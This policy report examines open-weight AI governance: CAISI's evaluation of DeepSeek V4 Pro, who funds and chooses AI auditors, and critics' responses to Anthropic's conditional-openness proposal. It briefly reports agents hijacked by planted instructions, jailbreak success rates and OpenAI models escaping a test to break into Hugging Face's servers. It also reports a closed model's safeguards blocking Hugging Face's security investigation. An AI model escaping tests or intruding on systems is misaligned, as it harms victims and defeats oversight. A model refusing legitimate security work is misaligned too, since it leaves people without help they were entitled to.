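To work out the eight-month gap, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treated each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimated the chance of a correct answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. It then converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were around 13 times better on any given task.

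CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. This suits a general ranking, but an assessor deciding whether to allow a release would care much more about hacking than about olympiad mathematics, where V4 Pro scored 96% or more on all three tests. The UK institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking. Barry, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, reached a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimates cover different models and dates, but they somewhat support CAISI's broad finding that open models lag by months.

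DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 Pro look about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference may come partly from which tests each chose to report. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check it was running the model properly.

The agency also published results that favoured DeepSeek, which it could have left out if it were determined to make Chinese models look bad. In 2025 it had found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than the best DeepSeek model, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

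The Commerce Department's use of the first evaluation is more troubling. Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it showed American AI "dominates", and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Under conditional openness, by contrast, weak models are the ones developers may publish. Nine months later, Lutnick's department suspended Fable 5 for foreign users. A developer might accept every number CAISI publishes and still not want CAISI to decide who may release a model.

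Several of the 2025 findings would also be irrelevant to that decision. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, and that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. Companies choosing a model should want to know about these findings, but they do not show that DeepSeek's models give attackers new abilities.

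When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This result bears more directly on misuse, but it matters less for open weights than it seems to. In its later evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that people who run an open model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreaks.

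There is little good evidence of how open-source developers received these evaluations. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a post on a technology site, describes a split on the forum Hacker News over V4 Pro. Supporters of the model posted their own tests, in which it matched the leading models on advanced academic problems for much less money. Others pointed to a popular thread that called NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek "a hit piece", though the thread may have been about the 2025 evaluation. Hacker News commenters are self-selected, and many have never published a model, so the split isn't a reliable measure of what open-source developers think.

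### Who pays the assessors and who appoints them

The obvious candidates for assessor differ in who could pressure them. The table also includes METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and two kinds of private auditor.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who chooses it | Access to unreleased models | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The British government | The British government | When companies agree | Results, with some tests kept private |
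| CAISI | The US government | The Commerce Department | When companies agree | The same |
| METR | Donors, at least for its joint project with RAND | It is self-governing | When companies agree | Its project with RAND aims to share results widely |
| SB 813 verification organisation | Usually the company it assesses | A California agency approves it and the company hires it | By contract | A yearly report on methods and funding |
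| White House accord auditor | The signatory company | The signatory company | Whatever the company gives it | The company's board receives its reports |

UK AISI probably has the best claim to independence from the American dispute, since it answers to neither the Commerce Department nor the laboratories. It is also much larger than CAISI, which Sanger (2026) calls "a bit player" in the American debate. But it works for a government, and governments change their AI policies. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, created to test models before release, and the Trump administration renamed it. According to the Associated Press, it later stopped publishing its research.

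California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency approve "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until the start of 2028 to set the requirements. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

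SB 813 became weaker as it went through the legislature. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show three changes that matter here:

- At first, a developer whose model had been certified would have had a defence against some lawsuits. A later version only presumed that such a developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.
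- One version barred an assessor from depending financially on the company it assessed. The final law dropped that condition and allows payment at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
- Legislators removed a new state commission that would have set standards for auditors. The California State Assembly's analysis of that version lists members including a representative of workers and the head of the state accountancy board.

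The small company in the earlier examples could hire one of these organisations before publishing its 5×10^25 FLOP model. A good report might reassure customers and help the company in court if someone later misused the model. But the report would not give the company a right to publish, and a regulator could ignore it.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have an interest that could reasonably impair their independence. The state could remove auditors who broke the rules. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature. The chamber's representative said that no agreed standards existed for judging auditors and that a registry without them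 would "breed distrust". The lack of standards would also affect anyone asking an auditor to apply a danger threshold, because two registered auditors could use different baselines in good faith.

Illinois goes further than California by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The small company would probably not need one, because its revenue is too low for the heavier duties in SB 315.

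The signatories of the White House accord also agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. Each company may choose its auditor a month before it has settled what the auditor should check. The signatories, who include Meta and Nvidia, plan to meet regularly to set the standards themselves.

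Most of these audits would not assess whether a model is too dangerous to release with open weights. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and the accord's auditors will check whether controls and monitoring work. An auditor could confirm that Meta fully followed its own safety policy without judging whether the model was too dangerous to publish.

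### Money, shared staff and secret tests

An auditor that depends on a few large clients has a reason to please them. SB 813 forbids tying an auditor's pay to its findings, but a company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Open-source developers have a further worry because the clients with the most money for audits sell closed models. A firm that earned most of its income from Anthropic and OpenAI might find it awkward to tell the public that a free competing model was safe.

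Donations avoid that problem. For example, the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund run by the conference organisation TED, supports Canary, the joint project of METR and the research institute RAND, according to RAND's *Canary*. But open-source developers may reasonably ask whether an assessor's donors also pay for campaigns to restrict open models. A list of donors, with amounts, would let them check. SB 813 has a similar requirement that approved organisations report changes in funding that affect their independence.

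Few people know how to test advanced models, and many of them have worked for several of the parties. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden administration's 2023 agreement with AI companies, has also consulted for Anthropic. Banning everyone with such connections would leave an assessor short of skilled staff. AB 1405's narrower rule against job negotiations during an audit is more practical, but it doesn't address people hired from a laboratory who already share its view of open models.

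Assessors have a good reason to keep some tests secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then no longer reliably measure ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results seem at first to show this happening. It came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, but on CAISI's private test of converting software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

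But V4 Pro did just as badly by comparison on a hacking test that CAISI did not list as held out, scoring 32% against 71%. It may just be worse at long practical tasks than at exam questions. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because they can't see the private tests. This problem is worse with the NSA's classified tests for the federal review.

An assessor could keep a test secret without asking for blind trust. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand, which would reveal nothing about them but let anyone confirm later that they had not changed. It could release old questions once it had replaced them. For tests that would always be dangerous to publish, such as those on biological weapons, a second assessor with a different funder could repeat the work under the same confidentiality.

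### What open-source developers ask for

No known survey measures whether open-source developers trust UK AISI, CAISI, METR or private auditors. Claims either way rest on forum threads, a few open letters and trade group statements.

Open-source advocates' organisations have said more about regulators than about assessors. In their letter on SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for regular updates to the criteria and a say for the open-source community. The industry letter of July 2026 asked for restrictions to be tied to demonstrated harms. These requests suggest that the groups would prefer public criteria, evidence that others can examine and a part in the decision, but none of them is known to have described the assessor it would accept.

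California now gives the open-source community less say in the decision than SB 1047 would have, since that bill included a board seat for it. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, but the law does not mention open-source developers. The agency could still invite them, because it may consult start-ups and any other group it considers relevant.

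Public test methods would be more useful to open-source advocates than to the closed laboratories, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on published weights. K3's weights and ExploitBench are both public, so a sceptic could check the 32% score without permission from UK AISI, CAISI or Moonshot, but she could not check the American models' scores in the same way because their public versions have safeguards on. If the baseline is a closed model, the open developer has to take half of the comparison on trust. Using the best existing open model as the baseline would let the sceptic check both scores, but it would give a stricter result for a model like K3.

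She might also worry that an assessor will lean towards blocking models. If someone uses a model it approved in an attack, everybody will know who approved it, but nobody may ever find out that a model it blocked was harmless. To help with this, the assessor could publish its predictions as well as its verdicts, such as how likely it thinks a serious attack with the model is within a year of release. After a few dozen approved models, outsiders could start to see whether it had been exaggerating the danger, though learning anything about very rare disasters would take much longer.

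## Whether the offer has changed critics' positions

Careful drafting and independent testing might make conditional openness more credible, but they still have to convince people. The best opportunity to see whether they do came in July 2026, when Anthropic made its offer during a public argument about open weights. Hundreds of companies and developers had a reason to reply.

### What would count as a change

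The offer has changed a critic's position if she opposed a rule before, accepts it now, and cites the offer or a particular safeguard as her reason. For example, an open-source developer might say that she used to reject every threshold but would now accept one of 10^26 FLOP, provided that no one except the legislature could lower it.

Critics can also change their positions for reasons other than trust in a promise. A company may drop its objections because it has stopped publishing weights and now sells access. A researcher may come to favour restrictions because new models can do more damage than he expected. Anyone who changed position before 27 July cannot have been responding to what Anthropic wrote that day.

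In judging whether critics have changed their positions, the kind of rule they accept matters as much as their reason for accepting it. A transparency duty requires a developer to publish or report things such as safety plans or serious accidents but leaves the developer free to release the model, whereas a release threshold lets someone stop the release. A critic who favors openness could welcome a transparency duty and still reject a release threshold.

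### The letter of 24 July

Kimi K3's release and reports that Washington might act against Chinese models prompted the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Most of the text that Microsoft published is about the economy. The letter argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, that competition spreads the gains from AI, and that customers who run a model themselves can't get locked in to one supplier. It asks the government to widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

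The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find faults that a single company would miss. It favours rigorous evaluation, and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

That last phrase is hard to combine with a release threshold, because if a protection has to wait for demonstrated harm, the model weights used to cause it will already be public. Harm done with one model could still justify restricting the next, and some signatories might accept that, but the letter doesn't propose it.

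The list of signatories grew quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports 25 companies on the first day, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports 77 organisations around the time Anthropic replied. By 29 July, Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* put the number at nearly 150. Willison (2026) counted 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports more than 270 within two weeks of the launch.

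If those counts are right, about 190 of the signatories joined after they could have read Anthropic's offer. They evidently still thought the letter was needed. But signing it didn't mean rejecting the offer, because the letter doesn't discuss mandatory testing, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he agreed with much of the letter.

The three open-source organisations that wrote to Senator Wiener about SB 1047 in 2024 (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face) all signed the 2026 letter. In 2024 they asked for thresholds that a regulator would update regularly, but the 2026 letter contains no threshold. Their views may have hardened, though a text that 270 companies can sign will usually be vaguer than one written by three organisations.

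### What Anthropic's reply left open

In his statement, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asked for mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He approved of industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

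Amodei came close to the letter's position on one point. Its signatories object to assuming that closed systems are safer, and Anthropic says that whether open models add risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". But they disagree about when the evidence is needed. Amodei wants it before release because he fears that a capable model could quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

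The July statement doesn't say how capable a model must be to count as "sufficiently capable", who would decide, or what would happen to a model that failed. Anthropic had answered some of these questions elsewhere. Its policy framework proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP together with tests of revenue or research spending, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* says that the company had proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models.

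The missing consequence matters most because it determines whether Anthropic was asking for a transparency duty or a release threshold. The table lists three possibilities.

| After a failed test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the result | It can release the model and withdraw it later | It can release the model but can't withdraw it |
| The developer must reduce the risk first | Filters and monitoring on its own servers may be enough | The protection has to survive other people's modifications |
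| Nobody may release the model | The company can still use it internally | The same, and outside users get nothing to download |

Only the first is purely a transparency duty. Under the second, far more closed models than open ones could still pass a test that treats both alike, since a company can change the filters on its servers in an afternoon. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open models safer. Such methods would narrow the gap if they work, but he called them only promising.

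In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under an unpublished standard. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. The Next Web pointed out that this resembles the open-weights camp's argument. Selling access to a model is different from giving away its weights, so Anthropic's objection doesn't contradict its position on open weights. Still, Anthropic had just lost three weeks of sales and was well placed to see why developers would want the standard in writing.

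### Critics who took the offer as a restriction

Xe Iaso wrote the most direct reply from a developer, drafted in late July and posted on 24 September. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) argues that mandatory safety testing is "functionally a ban" and complains that Anthropic explained it only in vague snippets. Iaso infers that bureaucrats would review models before anyone could release them, and that this would keep progress inside the big companies.

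Iaso gives the example of a local model used to summarise chat messages and operate software tools. It is based on a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 35 billion parameters, an eightieth as many as Kimi K3. Almost any threshold meant for the most capable models would exempt it, and the passage Iaso quotes from Amodei includes the exemption for less capable models. The offer should therefore have reassured Iaso, but it did not, partly because it is vague. Iaso also doubts that anyone can say whose values a model should follow, and a precise threshold would not remove that doubt.

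*How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, published in August by the political magazine *The American Conservative*, offers a similar reading. It reports that Amodei does not advocate a ban on open weights as a category, but says that mandatory testing and a crackdown on distillation could still significantly restrict open models. That may be true, depending on what happens after a model fails a test.

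David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, had opposed Anthropic long before the offer. In October 2025 he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour your own company. Just before Amodei's statement, Sacks wrote that Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source".

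In mid-August, Amodei tried again in a post on X. He said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and capability. He wanted rules that allow open models but also address their particular dangers. This was somewhat more specific than the July offer. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Sacks' reply that any such agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Sacks said that models would queue for approval and that China would not adopt the same constraints.

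Sacks added that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Jeremy Howard made a similar argument in 2023. A firmer promise about the threshold would not answer this objection, and it would answer the complaint about queues only for developers whose models are exempt.

Other critics concentrated on who would profit. AI Central observes that Anthropic's proposals matched its commercial position. The Hindustan Times editorial says that they favour "whoever already owns the compute", and notes that Nvidia sells more chips when many small companies build models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) says self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the discussion. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models even though he said the ban would have protected American AI companies from competition.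 That is some evidence against the simplest charge of self-interest, but few critics gave him credit for it.

The people who post replies are probably not typical, since a developer who felt reassured by the statement had little reason to write about it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* accepted within three days that Anthropic wanted something narrower than a ban. But nothing suggests that the firm had opposed Anthropic before, so its view doesn't show that a critic changed position.

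### What Lambert, Huang and the open-source organisations wanted

Two weeks before the offer, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, predicted in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that the level at which the government claims a right to review models "will shift over time". He expected it to rise much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their makers lobby better. This worried him more than the possibility that officials would lower it. A promise never to lower the threshold would not solve this problem, because an open developer could keep everything it was allowed on the first day and still fall further behind every year.

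Lambert thought the most likely next step, within about six months, was a government ban or indefinite delay on any open model clearly better than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. By early December the government had not publicly imposed either. Lambert also called Anthropic's campaign over distillation regulatory capture and urged the open-source community to concede nothing on it.

He was less absolute about dangerous capabilities. He called the handling of open models at Mythos' level "a hard question" and thought a flat ban was probably the wrong answer. He wrote that only a global agreement on managing the risks could put a ceiling on open models, and he thought the world was not close to one. Amodei also says in his statement that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Sacks expects China to refuse, but Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may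 be possible because it is in China's interest too. Despite their many disagreements, all three treat China's participation as important to whether testing makes sense.

Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, signed the July letter, and he is not known to have accepted a release threshold since. In October he lectured to a Harvard class on AI safety. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists four reasons why people want open models:

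- **Business.** Investors want to protect their companies, and large firms want cheap versions of the products that complement their own.
- **Science.** Openness supports education and research, including research on safety. Lambert puts himself in this group.
- **Power.** People doubt that any one group can govern the technology safely.
- **Freedom.** People ask why anyone should get to control it.

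The list does not include distrust of a moving threshold, though the worry about power is related to it. A reliable threshold would help most with the second reason, since researchers can do a lot with models well below the frontier, but it would do little to address the last two. Many of the people Anthropic was addressing want something that no threshold provides, which may explain the cool reception better than the vagueness of the offer does.

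SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, as saying that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". He wrote this when he shared the letter on 24 July, three days before Anthropic's statement, so he was not replying to it. Some headlines put him and Amodei together, but he was not as close to Amodei's position as he sounded.

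Earlier that week, in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang had argued that companies should make powerful models safe through testing and quick fixes, without restricting access from the outset. He saw testing as a way to improve models people could already use, whereas Amodei wanted it done before release. Quick fixes work poorly once a model's weights are public. The next day Huang told Axios (2026) that some companies, which he didn't name, hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

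Hugging Face's clearest statement in the dispute is its signature on the letter. It had a new reason to value open models that July. After OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company tried to investigate with a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models but still won’t sign* says the closed model was probably Fable 5. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The attack showed Hugging Face what it would lose if open models were restricted, though an attack by a highly capable AI system might also have pushed a company towards supporting restrictions.

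The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, is not among the companies listed under the letter. In September it endorsed the letter's arguments about access and competition, but its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) also calls for developers to publish their training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. It cites a study in which researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and watched what the model memorised and forgot, which they could not have done with weights alone.

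The post doesn't discuss Anthropic's offer. It holds that people should be free to use, study, modify and share AI without asking permission, by which it means permission from the rights owner. A government could in theory impose a danger threshold without breaking that principle. But an organisation that considers published weights only a partial success is unlikely to see permission to publish some of them as much of a concession.

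### Companies that did change

OpenAI and Google made the quickest change of the summer. Neither had signed the letter on Friday 24 July, but both had by Monday. According to Axios, the change happened over the weekend, before Amodei published his statement. Both companies moved away from restrictions, and neither is known to have cited a safeguard. OpenAI had previously accused DeepSeek of violating its terms by distilling its models, but the letter defends distillation as a legitimate technique, with an exception for unlawful methods.

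Meta changed direction twice. After years of publishing the weights of its Llama models, it released Muse Spark in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes Muse Spark as the company's first frontier model and its first without open weights. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also treats the release as a turn away from the Llama strategy. This could look like a conversion to conditional openness, because Meta published its weaker models and kept the strongest one private.

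Meta's actions in August make that reading difficult. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough for a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In an accompanying essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) adds that the essay tried to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. These reasons are about competition and principle. If Meta had kept Muse Spark private in April because of the danger, it would have needed to explain what made a newer version safe enough by August.

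Business interest probably explains both turns better. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, so it could keep a strong model private and still give away a smaller one. Under the licence for the open version of Muse Spark that followed, services that run the model for customers need a separate agreement with Meta above $20 million in revenue, according to Lambert's lecture. The licence of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Open developers evidently accept some conditions on who may use a model and how, at least when they write the conditions themselves.

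### Accepting transparency without accepting a threshold

Governor Newsom was the most prominent opponent of SB 1047 to accept its successor, signing SB 53 a year after his veto. The new law still concentrated on the largest developers, a focus he had criticised in SB 1047, but its duties were much lighter. Developers have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and nothing in the law forbids a release. Because SB 53 is a transparency law, his signing it is weak evidence of whether he would accept a threshold for release.

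SB 53 also offers a test of whether safeguards change critics' positions, because legislators had removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope. No clear example has come to light of an open-source opponent of SB 1047 naming that change as a reason for accepting the new bill. About two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Evidently, he was not reassured by the bill's lighter duties or by a revenue condition that spared small companies most of those duties.

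Even someone who welcomed SB 53 could consistently oppose Anthropic's testing proposal, because publishing a safety plan takes an open developer some time and perhaps causes some embarrassment, while a developer that fails a test might have to give up the model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), published two weeks after Anthropic's statement, warned against domestic rules that penalise open-weight systems. Whether a test for all models would penalise them depends on what happens to a model that fails, which Anthropic did not specify.

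Safety groups and open-source groups are not known to have issued a joint statement on where a threshold should be. Employees of companies on both sides, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, did sign "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. But that request is about speed, and a person could support it with any view of open weights.

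Technical research offers more common ground. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, a researcher argues that anyone who takes AI safety seriously has to take the risks of open weights seriously, and describes a research agenda for managing them. If researchers learned to build protections that survive modification, more open models could pass a safety test. The two sides would then disagree about fewer models, without either having to trust the other's promises.

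Reflection AI, an American open-model company, came closest to accepting a capability threshold, but it did so before Anthropic made its offer. According to press coverage that Lambert quotes, the company's representative argued at a 9 June meeting about the new federal review that open-source models should have exemptions "based on their capabilities". This position is close to conditional openness, since it implies that officials might review a sufficiently capable open model. But Reflection had not yet released a public model and stood to benefit from an exemption for weaker ones. It was also asking for relief from a review that the government had already announced, and in July it signed the letter against premature restrictions.
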